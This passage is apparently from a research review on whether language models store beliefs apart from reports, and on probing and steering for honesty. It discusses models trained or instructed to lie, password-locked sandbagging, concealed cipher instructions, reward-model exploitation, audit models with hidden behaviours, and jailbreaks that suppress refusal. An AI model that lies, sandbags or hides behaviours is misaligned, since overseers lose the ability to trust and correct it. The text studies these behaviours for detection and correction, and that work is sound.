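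A truth direction is supposed to represent a judgment, so its closest counterpart is the harmfulness direction, which also transfers unevenly between topics. The refusal direction represents a decision, so its counterpart would be a direction for whether to report the truth. If these pairings are right, some of the contrast between a simple refusal direction and several truth directions comes from comparing a decision with a judgment.

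Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) also affect the harm and refusal signals differently. Some suppressed the refusal signal while activations at the last instruction token still marked the request as harmful. Prompts written to persuade the model sometimes changed the harm signal too. Fine-tuning that made models accept harmful requests left the harm signal almost unchanged.

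This signal, which Zhao and colleagues call the model's "belief" about harm, measures how similar a request is to a set of example requests, so it can miss harm that the examples don't cover. On a separate content moderation dataset, the signal from Qwen2 identified only 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding examples from the matching category raised this to at least 83%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a request as harmless.

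### A belief and a decision about what to say

The parallel claim about honesty is that a model first represents what is true and then separately decides whether to say it. Write the belief as b, which is +1 if the model believes a van has crashed and −1 if it believes the van has not. Write the reporting decision as p, which is +1 for honest and −1 for lying. The answer to "Has it crashed?" is then

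a = b × p

where +1 means yes and −1 means no. A model that believes the van has crashed but decides to lie gives (+1) × (−1) = −1, so it says no.

On this picture, editing p could make a model lie without changing what it knows, much as removing the refusal direction leaves knowledge scores mostly intact. But changing b also reverses the answer, so a reversed answer alone doesn't show that the edit changed only p.

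If a model's beliefs are stored apart from its reports, it should at least be possible to read the truth from its activations while it lies. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label factual statements "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. On simple affirmative statements, the deceptive instruction lowered the share of correct labels from 97% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 98% to 16% in Gemma-2-9B. But models often did not comply. Mistral 7B still labeled 92% of these statements correctly, and Gemma labeled 44% of negated statements correctly, which is closer to guessing than to consistent lying.

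For each of three types of instruction, Long and colleagues trained separate probes on Llama and Gemma to predict the label that the instruction called for. The probes used activations at the last token before the model's answer. Their accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma for all three types. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and that later layers change which label it outputs.

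The probes can't show that the model stores what it believes apart from what it reports, though it may. Under the deceptive instruction, the required label is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other when its sign is reversed. The activations therefore contain information about the truth, but perhaps only because they encode the false answer the model is about to give.

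Long and colleagues also compared sparse autoencoder features across the instructions. In Llama, the deceptive instruction changed the features most around layers 10 to 16, while the truthful and neutral instructions produced nearly the same features, with cosine similarities above 0.95. The shift under the deceptive instruction could reflect a decision about what to report, or just the wording of that instruction, which calls the model "dishonest" and tells it to answer incorrectly. The researchers ran no interventions that could separate these explanations.

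### Why an honest training set is ambiguous

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu designed a game to separate the truth from the coming answer. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial:

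| User | Secret bit | Answer called for | Code | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | L = 0, K = 1 | K |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L = 0, K = 1 | L |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K = 0, L = 1 | L |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | K = 0, L = 1 | K |

The codes change between trials, so K means 1 in some and 0 in others, and a probe can't succeed just by reading which letter comes next. But in every ally trial, the truth still matches the meaning of the answer the model is about to give. A probe trained only on ally trials therefore gets the same labels whether the researcher calls them "the secret bit" or "the answer called for". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

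The ambiguity becomes visible when researchers apply the probe to rival trials, where the two labels are opposites. Suppose the probe has learned to read the coming answer. It gives a low score when the bit is 1, because the model is about to say 0, and a high score when the bit is 0. It then ranks every pair of trials backwards as a truth probe, for an AUROC of 0, and correctly as an answer probe, for an AUROC of 1. Whatever the probe has learned, its two scores on rival trials must add up to 1:

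AUROC for truth + AUROC for the answer called for = 1

Jayabahu compared probes trained only on ally trials with probes trained on both kinds. Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for lying to rivals, and others received instructions to lie. The table gives the AUROC for the secret bit at the final layer, on rival trials that the probes had not seen:

| Model | Training or instruction | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
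|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewarded, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewarded, different settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

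We would expect a score near zero, such as 0.006, if the probe reads the answer the model is about to give. If the model had erased or hidden the truth, the score should be near 0.5.

The last two models had not learned to lie consistently. Each gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time because the bit was random. Their answers to rivals therefore did not depend on the bit, and the probes trained on allies did not reverse.

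Training on both kinds of trial works because a probe that reads the coming answer gets the rival examples wrong. A linear probe also can't recover the true bit by combining the coming answer, a, with the type of user, p (+1 for allies, −1 for rivals). The bit is 1 when (a, p) is (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and 0 when it is (−1, +1) or (+1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no weighted sum of a and p separates them. The perfect scores suggest that the activations contain the bit in some other form.

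### From the secret bit to the answer

The layers at which the probes fail also fit the two-stage picture. In the models whose ally-trained probes reversed at the final layer, probes trained the same way on earlier layers could rank rival trials perfectly. In one Gemma run, the score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and was zero from layer 29 to the end. In the four rewarded models tested, the directions from the two training sets were almost the same in early layers, with cosine similarities above 0.9, but the similarity fell to between 0.53 and 0.59 by the final layer. So the direction a probe learns seems to follow the bit in early layers and the answer in late layers.

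A similar split appeared as Llama learned to deceive. Over three training runs on a version of the game without codes, the score at a middle layer never dropped below 0.86, while the final-layer score eventually fell to zero. Alex Mallen and coauthors, whom Jayabahu cites, had earlier found that in models trained to give false answers, middle-layer probes usually followed the correct answer, while later-layer probes sometimes followed the output.

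These results show that information about the truth remains in the activations, but not that a belief remains. One reason is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit from a rule. For example, it might be told that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In an instructed Gemma, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed near chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas the bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But the model lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time and answered allies correctly only 73.3%, so the test did not combine an inferred fact with reliable lying.

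The probes being compared also differ in more than their labels. Those trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. He reports scores only on new rival trials, where a probe that predicted the model's upcoming answer and reversed it would also score 1.000. The training data make that explanation unlikely, but the results don't show that the same probe works on new ally trials. The method also requires labeled examples of lying, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying yet.

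A related problem affects studies that train a new probe for each condition. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B under 14 instructions about how to treat rivals. When he trained a new probe on ally trials for each instruction, the probes' scores on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single probe trained under another instruction scored at least 0.875 on all of them. Under one instruction, the new probe and the single probe both classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986. Most of the instructions' apparent effect on the model's representation of truth came from retraining the probe.

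### Readable does not mean controlling

If the direction from both kinds of trial represented a belief that the model uses, we might expect steering along it to change the answers. Jayabahu found that this direction was the better truth probe, but steering along it had less effect than steering along the direction from ally trials. In an instructed Gemma at layer 32, steering along the ally direction raised the share of truthful answers to rivals from 16% to 93% when the bit was 1. Steering along the direction from both kinds of trial raised it only from 37% to 52%, and never produced a truthful answer when the bit was 0.

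Even the stronger effect doesn't show that the model is deciding what to report. Adding the same vector in every trial may just make the answer "1" more likely, which would make the model look more truthful when the bit is 1 and less truthful when it is 0. Steering along the ally direction mostly produced this pattern in two models that were working out the bit from a rule. New probes could still partly recover the bit after ablation, so unchanged behavior doesn't show that the model wasn't using that information.

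*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap without asking models to lie. When the evidence in a prompt contradicts common sense, a model's activations can indicate the answer the evidence supports even when its yes-or-no output does not. Here too, the answer can be read from a direction in the activations, but that direction does not control the output. A mismatch between a model's internal information and its output therefore does not by itself show that the model decided to deceive.

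Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, told Llama-2-70b-chat to lie and found 46 attention heads, in five layers, where an intervention made it answer honestly instead. They located the important layers partly through activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. If the copied activations come from an honest run on the same question, they may contain the honest answer, so the result doesn't show that these heads control only the decision to lie.

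*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) comes closer to the refusal result. Switching off parts of the model at what the paper calls dummy tokens made the model worse at lying and returned it to telling the truth. These tokens drew information from the subject of the question around layer 10, and from the words that told the model to lie around layers 11 and 12. The model did not use them this way when told to be truthful. The dummy tokens may play the same role in lying that the template tokens play in refusal, combining what the model knows with what it has been told to do. The experiment shows only half of the separation, because it did not also change the model's belief while leaving its reporting decision alone.

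### What would separate belief from report

No published experiment appears to have separated belief from honest or dishonest reporting as Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal. The nearest result is in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which compares the color that Qwen2.5-3B reports with the color it uses when applying a rule. Intervening on one set of directions changed the reported color every time and never changed the conclusion from the rule. Intervening on another set changed the conclusion every time and the reported color 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in another model, Falcon3. These results show that a report and an inference can rely on different parts of an activation, but they don't show how a model represents a decision to lie, because the color task didn't test one.

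A similar experiment on honesty would need to measure the model's answer and also something else that depends on its belief. Suppose a model answers buyers' questions about vans and also decides which vans to send for a crash inspection, with no reason to make that decision dishonestly. If b and p are separate, different interventions should have these effects:

| Intervention | Crashed van, told to be honest | Uncrashed van, told to be honest | Crashed van, told to lie | Crashed van sent for inspection |
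|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Yes" | "No" | "No" | yes |
| Move belief toward "no crash" | "No" | "No" | "Yes" | no |
| Move reporting toward lying | "No" | "Yes" | "No" | yes |
| Make the word "No" more likely | "No" | "No" | "No" | yes |

All three interventions make a model that has been told to be honest say "No" about a crashed van, so that answer alone can't distinguish them. The uncrashed van distinguishes lying from a bias toward "No", and the inspection distinguishes both from a change in belief. The prompt should give evidence of the crash without stating it, so that a direction can't succeed by changing the model's copy of a sentence in the prompt. The researchers should also apply the belief and reporting directions to the same tokens at comparable strengths, which the refusal experiment did not do.

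Researchers should also repeat the test with a model that has an incentive to lie but no instruction to, because the reporting direction might otherwise represent only obedience to an order to lie. If every direction that changed what the model told buyers also changed which vans it sent for inspection, that would be evidence against the model deciding what to report separately from what it believes. Honesty would then be harder to remove without damaging what the model knows.

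## Does steering along an honesty direction make models more honest?

If a model stores what it believes separately from what it reports, adding the right direction might make it report its beliefs more often. Researchers have tried this since 2023, with mixed results. In the most successful study, one steering vector raised honesty in four quite different settings. In tests at Anthropic, a steering vector helped less than prompting or fine-tuning.

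### From TruthfulQA to MASK

Kenneth Li and coauthors introduced inference-time intervention in 2023. They trained probes on individual attention heads to separate true answers from false ones, picked the heads whose probes did best, and shifted those heads' outputs toward truth while the model generated text. Alpaca, an early chat model based on Llama, answered 32.5% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully without the intervention and 65.1% with it. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues also reported gains on TruthfulQA from steering Llama-2 chat models toward honesty.

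TruthfulQA is a poor test of honesty, though. It consists of questions that many people answer with a common falsehood, and a model that believes the falsehood and repeats it is being honest but gets the question wrong. A higher score could mean that steering made the model report its beliefs more often, or just that it made the model more likely to reject popular myths.

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, measures honesty separately from accuracy. In one item, the model plays a campaign staffer for Joe Biden, and a voter asks whether Biden kept a promise to cancel $10,000 of student debt per person. A judge model identifies the answer the model gave in that role and the answer it gave when asked neutrally. Honesty is the share of items on which these answers match. Accuracy compares the neutral answer with the facts.

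Suppose a model believes the right answer to 80 of 100 questions but contradicts its beliefs on 40 of the questions under pressure. Its accuracy is 80% and its honesty is 60%. Steering that halves the contradictions raises honesty to 80% and leaves accuracy unchanged. MASK scores can mislead if steering damages the model, because garbled or evasive answers may not count as lies even though they aren't honest.

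### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues compared honesty methods in five settings, all with Claude models. Two use the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, and one of these is part of MASK. The other, called harm pressure, consists of multiple-choice questions that Claude answers correctly unless the user seems to intend harm, so its honesty without any intervention is 0% by construction. Claude often refuses such questions, so the researchers start its reply with an opening parenthesis, which gets it to choose a letter.

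The other three settings use models that the researchers fine-tuned to lie or hide something. One model does well on math problems only when the prompt contains a password. Another follows instructions written in a simple cipher and then denies having received any. The third has learned to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers during training and conceal that it does so.

The steering vector came from one pair of conversations. Both began with a harmful system prompt and a question about whether the assistant had harmful goals. The assistant confessed to having them in one conversation and denied it in the other. Wang and colleagues subtracted one conversation's activations from the other's at the last token, in a middle layer, and added the difference at strengths between 1 and 2.

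Steering made the models more honest, but less so than simpler methods did. Without any intervention, honesty averaged 27% across the five settings. Fine-tuning the models on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt as well raised it to 65%. None of the methods used examples from the test settings, so the gains can't come from teaching the models the right answers.

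Steering did worse on a second test, in which Wang and colleagues asked models whether transcripts contained false statements. Unsteered models had an average AUROC of 0.82, and honesty fine-tuning with a suitable prompt raised it to 0.88. Steered models averaged 0.54, barely better than guessing. A model that had only become more honest should have judged the transcripts at least as well as before, so steering probably disrupted something else that the task depends on.

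They also tried adding random noise to a middle layer. This did not generally increase honesty, but it worked extremely well on the password-locked model. So a vector could make that model look more honest just by disrupting the habit it had learned in fine-tuning.

Models that developers have trained to censor offer a less artificial test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, so they seem to know many of the facts. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness:

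| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| Honesty system prompt | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 40.2 |
| Steering | 59.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 truthful answers placed in the prompt | 66.1 | 25.8 |
| Text completion without the chat format | 62.9 | 34.8 |

Steering scored higher than fine-tuning on the larger model but much lower on the smaller one. It scored higher than the honesty prompt on both. However, the score rewards complete answers as well as true ones. On the larger model, steering lowered the share of replies containing a falsehood from 36.6% to 24.8%. On the smaller model, that share barely changed, from 45.4% to 46.4%, while refusals fell from 17.6% to 9.7%. So the smaller model's score rose because it answered more often and mentioned more facts.

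It is also hard to say how much of any gain in this study is due to honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also improved the models' answers, as did fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset. Casademunt and colleagues think some of the most successful methods work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. Steering might also work this way.

Steering has beaten prompting elsewhere. In a newsletter post, Glover tested models that had been told to hide a problem. When the prompt also asked them to answer honestly, they disclosed the problem at most 11% of the time, while steering raised this to between 77% and 99%. *AntiPaSTO*, which trains its steering method on pairs of contrasting words, reports that steering beat prompting by a wide margin on a small Gemma model. But it measured this on everyday moral dilemmas, and choosing the honest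 action is different from reporting one's own beliefs.

### Three steering rules and their costs

The strongest results come from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which studied Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios and had the models respond to each under an honest system prompt and under a malicious one. They averaged the activations over each response and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. The regression gives a unit honesty direction v̂ and a boundary m, the projection onto v̂ at which the classifier switches from "dishonest" to "honest".

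They then compared three ways to use the direction. Write p for an activation's projection onto v̂.

Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token, where g is the distance between the honest and dishonest averages:

x' = x + αg·v̂

Target steering changes only activations with p < m, and moves all of them to the same projection, s:

x' = x + (s − p)·v̂, where s = honest average + α × (standard deviation of the honest examples)

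Mirror steering also changes only activations with p < m, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary:

x' = x + 2α(m − p)·v̂

With α = 1, the last rule reflects the activation to the same distance on the honest side.

As an illustration, suppose the boundary is 5, the dishonest average is 3, and the honest examples average 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Three tokens would end up with these projections:

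| Token's original projection | Fixed, α = 1 | Target, α = 2 | Mirror, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (clearly dishonest) | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4.8 (just below the boundary) | 8.8 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 6 (honest) | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The middle row matters most for side effects. If that token comes from an ordinary request unrelated to lying, mirror steering hardly moves it, but target steering moves it as if it were part of a lie.

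In the experiments, the researchers used far higher strengths, with α = 4 for the fixed and mirror rules and α = 36 for the target rule. They picked these settings because they gave the best honesty scores while keeping the text coherent. The table gives the results on Llama-3.3-70B. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's, and 0.50 is parity:

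| Measure | Unsteered | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MMLU accuracy | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 0.50 | about 0.09 | about 0.09 | about 0.42 |

All three steering rules made the model much more honest on MASK. But with fixed or target steering, the judge preferred the unsteered model's answers to ordinary requests about nine times in ten. Mirror steering produced a slightly smaller honesty gain but kept most of the model's usefulness.

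Target steering does so much damage on Llama because ordinary tokens in that model have projections near or below the boundary, as in the middle row of the example. Ordinary tokens in Qwen do not, and target steering there raised MASK honesty from 63.2% to 78.4% while changing MMLU accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points. This is the best evidence that honesty steering can work without greatly reducing a model's knowledge. The damage from a given rule depends heavily on the model, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

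### One vector in four settings

The researchers found the vector using malicious system prompts, then applied it unchanged in four other settings, including MASK. Gains on MASK were largest for questions about known facts and facts provided in the prompt, and smaller for questions about statistics.

Another was a version of the party game Among Us, in which two impostors have to deceive the other players to win. Steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. Win rate is an indirect measure of honesty, since impostors also lose if they play badly. The researchers argue that bad play doesn't explain the result, because neither kind of steering measurably reduced the model's abilities. But in their own tests on the same model, target steering lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. The 80% win rate with mirror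 steering is stronger evidence, as is the result on Qwen, where steering did much less damage and the other players' win rate still rose well above its usual level.

The next test used AuditBench, a benchmark with models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviors and not confess to them. An investigator agent tried to discover these behaviors. It found 83% to 91% of them with the new steering vector as a tool, 42% to 44% without steering, and 35% to 39% with the original benchmark's honesty-steering tool.

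The last setting was a model with emergent misalignment, meaning that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, here risky financial advice, had made it misbehave much more widely. The fine-tuning had lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. A vector taken from the original model raised honesty to 79.4% with target steering and 74.6% with mirror steering. The overall rate of misaligned answers changed less, falling from 40.7% to 24.2% with target steering and 20.8% with mirror steering. So the vector seems to affect honesty more than good behavior overall, as we would want from an honesty direction.

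The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment doesn't rotate the honesty direction. Successful steering doesn't show this, because steering along the old direction would still work if the honesty direction had partly rotated. If fine-tuning had rotated it by 45 degrees, a push along the old direction would still move activations about 71% as far along the new direction as an equal push along the new direction itself, and a stronger push could make up the difference.

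How the vector works inside the model is less certain. In the tests with malicious system prompts, a judge scored Llama's honesty at 93 out of 100 under the honest prompt and 24 under the malicious one. Steering every token, including the prompt's, raised the malicious-prompt score to between 62 and 77, while steering only the response tokens raised it to between 38 and 42. Most of the benefit therefore depended on changing how the model processed the prompt. The researchers suggest that steering weakens the malicious instructions before the response begins. That would be a useful defense against such prompts, but it may do little for a model that lies without being told to. The results on Among Us and AuditBench are some evidence that the vector does more than weaken instructions, since the motive to deceive in those settings comes from the game or from training.

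### Honesty compared with other traits

The same paper steered two other traits with the same three rules, which allows a fairer comparison than we could make across papers. In each case, a malicious system prompt told the model to be dishonest, dismissive or abusive, and the researchers steered it back. The table gives the share of the lost score that steering recovered, calculated from the scores in the paper:

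| Model and rule | Honesty | Compassion | Non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama, target | 77% | 89% | 91% |
| Llama, mirror | 55% | 82% | 85% |
| Qwen, fixed | 78% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen, target | 56% | 90% | 101% |
| Qwen, mirror | 37% | 92% | 102% |

Honesty was the hardest of the three to restore in every row. This fits the activations, where honest and dishonest responses overlapped more along the honesty direction than compassionate and dismissive responses did along theirs.

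Part of the difference may come from what each judge scored. Warmth or abuse shows in the tone of almost any reply, whereas to score well on honesty, a reply had to disclose a specific fact despite the malicious prompt's instruction to suppress it. Steering every response in the same direction may be enough to change a model's tone, but an honest reply also requires the model to retrieve the right information. Refusal is more like tone, since a model can decline almost any request in the same few words.

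### Spreading the push across layers

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, asked whether honesty steering fails because it acts at only one layer. They found a direction at every layer from opposite instructions and PCA, much as Zou and colleagues had done. They then steered at all layers at once, with a strength that follows a bell curve:

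α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here ℓ is the layer, μ is the layer where steering is strongest, and σ sets how widely the steering spreads across layers. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets the full strength, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%.

They tested seven models on MASK. The table gives honesty scores in percent:

| Model | Unsteered | Best single layer | Bell curve |
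|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Bell-curve steering improved honesty in all seven models and beat single-layer steering in six. Single-layer steering made two of the Qwen models less honest, even though the researchers had searched for the best layer and strength. They ran this search on a quarter of MASK but reported scores on the whole benchmark, so the steered scores may be slightly too high.

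The distribution of steering strength across layers also affected the score. With the same total strength on Llama 3.1 8B, spreading it evenly over all layers gave 24.3%, and dividing it at random among the layers gave 27.6%. Concentrating it in a band around the best single layer gave 11.9%, well below the score without steering. The band also lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score, but by less. Steering only the best layer helps Llama, while steering it along with its neighbors does harm, which is a reason to doubt that the vector works by increasing a single quantity called honesty. None of these comparisons used a random direction, so they show that the choice of layers matters but not how much of the gain is specific to honesty.

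Góral and colleagues also found that steering beat fine-tuning, 38.0% to 28.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and 33.9% to 29.8% on Qwen 2.5 7B. This contradicts the Anthropic results less directly than it seems to, because Góral and colleagues fine-tuned the model to reproduce the effect of the same honesty directions, while Anthropic trained models on examples of honest conversations.

The best score in the table is only 41%, so these models still failed most of the questions. The models are small, and the researchers acknowledge that they focused on MASK, which doesn't measure the steering's effect on other abilities.

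### Why the results conflict

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that steering cut dishonest answers on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% for Wang and colleagues' steering. The paper attributes much of the difference to the choice of layer and the contrast data used to build the vector. Wang and colleagues used one pair of conversations and a middle layer, while the newer paper used 50 scenarios and tested every layer. Its honesty scores on Llama peaked sharply around layer 26 of 80, well before the middle.

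AuditBench offers some support for this. Both steering tools were tested on the same models, and one roughly doubled the investigator's success while the other slightly reduced it, so the difference can't come from one tool having easier models. It could come from the steering rule as well as the vector, and the researchers credit both. Other details of the setup may also have differed, because the researchers took the weaker tool's results from the original benchmark instead of rerunning it.

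But in the censored-model study, Casademunt and colleagues found that a vector from a single pair, modeled on Anthropic's, performed about as well as one from a much larger set of instruction pairs. So using more examples doesn't reliably produce a better vector. The 50 scenarios may have helped because they cover several ways of being dishonest, in the model's own words, rather than because of their number.

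Choosing the layer carefully isn't enough either. Góral and colleagues searched over layers, and steering still made two models less honest. They built their vectors from simple instructions using PCA, which has done worse than difference-in-means in at least one earlier comparison, so the vectors may have been poor at every layer.

The testbeds are another likely cause. The dishonest examples in the newer paper came from malicious system prompts, and MASK also uses a prompt to push the model into a role. Anthropic's harm-pressure setting has no such role, and three of Anthropic's five settings involve models with lies trained into them. A vector that weakens the effect of bad instructions should do better on MASK than on those settings. But the different testbeds can't explain the gap on MASK itself, where Anthropic used only the questions about known and provided facts, the categories on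 which the newer vector worked best.

The gap on MASK could instead reflect differences in the models, since one group steered Claude and the other steered Llama and Qwen, or in how strongly each group steered them. The newer paper chose steering strengths that kept the text coherent, but did not require good performance on ordinary requests. Two of its three rules would have failed that requirement on Llama. Mirror steering still cut dishonest answers on Llama by nearly half with a modest loss in performance, so stronger steering explains at most part of the gap.

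If the vector made the difference, a vector built with the 50-scenario recipe should also work well on Claude in Anthropic's five settings. If the testbeds made the difference, that vector should do well on MASK but poorly on harm pressure and the fine-tuned liars. A test of these explanations should include honesty prompts and random directions of the same length as controls. The newer paper compares its MASK scores only with those of the unsteered model, which shows that the vector works but not whether an honesty prompt would have worked as well.

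### Scoring honesty steering

Against the criteria for clean control, honesty steering does reasonably well on some models and poorly on others:

| Criterion | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Adding a direction cannot test this |
| Sufficiency | Partial. MASK honesty reached 81% on Llama-3.3-70B but at most 41% on seven smaller models |
| Steady dose response | Weak for fixed steering, where small changes in strength or layer sharply reduce the effect |
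| Few reversals | Steering one layer made two of seven models less honest. The averages don't show how many single answers got worse |
| Transfer | Good for one vector across four settings, weaker in Anthropic's five |
| Few side effects | From almost no loss of knowledge on Qwen3.6-27B to a loss of 16 points on Llama-3.3-70B |
| Intact fluency | Mostly good. Coherence scores on Llama fell from 95 to between 87 and 89, with more repetition under fixed steering |
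| Advantage over baselines | Mixed. Steering beat honesty prompts on censored models and lost to prompting and fine-tuning at Anthropic |

Refusal ablation seems to affect knowledge less than honesty steering does, since it changed most benchmark scores by about a point or less. But the comparison is incomplete, because some of the largest side effects of refusal ablation were on social behaviors such as sycophancy, while the honesty studies mostly measured knowledge and general helpfulness. An honesty vector could make a model blunt, or make it disclose things it should keep private, without lowering its MMLU score.

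Steering may also have turned some honest answers into lies, which the MASK averages would not show. Steering could have produced the rise from 53.6% to 81.2% by correcting about 28 lies in every 100 answers, or by correcting 40 and causing 12 new ones.

The necessity row has no result because all of these experiments push a model toward honesty. To test whether a model needs the direction to be honest, researchers have to remove it from a model that is already telling the truth.

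## What happens when a truth or honesty direction is removed or reversed?

One experiment ablated a truth direction, using yes-or-no answers about simple facts. It seems to be the closest anyone has come to removing honesty the way Arditi and colleagues removed refusal.

### Cones of truth directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, adapted the method that Wollschläger and colleagues had developed for refusal. They gave Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models short statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and told them to answer "Yes" or "No" according to whether each statement was accurate. The models got nearly all of them right. The researchers then searched for directions that met three requirements:

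- Adding the direction makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements.
- Ablating it makes the model answer "No" to true statements.
- Intervening on it barely changes the model's responses to ordinary instructions.

They looked for cones of one to five dimensions, sampled 64 directions from each, and measured the answer-switching rate, which is the share of correct answers that became wrong after ablation. The table gives the average rate in percent:

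| Dimensions of the cone | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 45.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three | 67.2 | 100 | 98.6 | 53.7 | 100 |
| Four | 78.9 | 100 | 91.2 | 43.1 | 98.6 |
| Five | 65.3 | 100 | 100 | 27.1 | 97.3 |

In the larger models, nearly every direction in a five-dimensional cone switched nearly every answer. In the smaller models, the directions worked less well as the cones gained dimensions, much as refusal directions did in small models. The interventions had little effect on ordinary instructions, with an average KL divergence of 0.026 to 0.045. Truth therefore seems at least as easy to remove as refusal.

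Yu and colleagues also argue that the cones reveal structure that difference-in-means misses. In Gemma 9B, the first axis of each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference-in-means direction, and the similarity for every other axis was within a hundred-millionth of zero. But two random vectors in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about plus or minus 0.02. Values this close to zero probably come from how the search constructs the axes, so they are weak evidence about truth.

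### What a switched answer shows

Yu and colleagues ablated the directions only on true statements, so the switching rate can't distinguish a model that lies from one that says "No" to everything. Suppose a model correctly judges 50 true statements and 50 false ones. Ablation could have any of these effects:

| Effect of ablation | True statements | False statements | Switching rate | Accuracy afterwards |
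|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes every answer toward "No" | "No" | "No" | 100% | 50% |
| Makes the model lie | "No" | "Yes" | 100% | 0% |
| Leaves the model guessing | half "No" | half "Yes" | 50% | 50% |

The results from adding the direction fit the first row best. Adding it makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements, which turns correct answers into wrong ones. An honesty direction should have little effect here, because the model was already answering honestly. A direction that moves the model's verdict toward "true", or just makes "Yes" more likely, would explain the results of both adding and ablating it. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed verdicts in a similar way.

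Some evidence suggests that the directions affect more than the word "Yes". Results were similar when the researchers asked for "true" or "false" instead, and some models answered "Sí" or "Nein" when allowed to use their whole vocabulary. But a general tendency to agree or disagree would also carry over to other words and languages. Asking "Is this statement false?" would help distinguish such a tendency from a change in how the model judges truth, because a model that has come to treat a true statement as false should answer "Yes" rather than disagree.

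The test also forced each model to choose between two words, so even a model badly damaged by ablation would have answered "Yes" or "No". The switching rate therefore can't reveal incoherence, although the low KL divergence on ordinary instructions makes severe damage unlikely. The researchers report no random-direction control, and they optimized the directions for the same kind of switch they later measured. The search doesn't work for every concept, though, since they found no meaningful cone for the sentiment of movie reviews.

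### Why zero is not always neutral

The effect of zeroing a projection depends on where the two groups of examples lie along the direction. The numbers in this table are made up to illustrate three possibilities:

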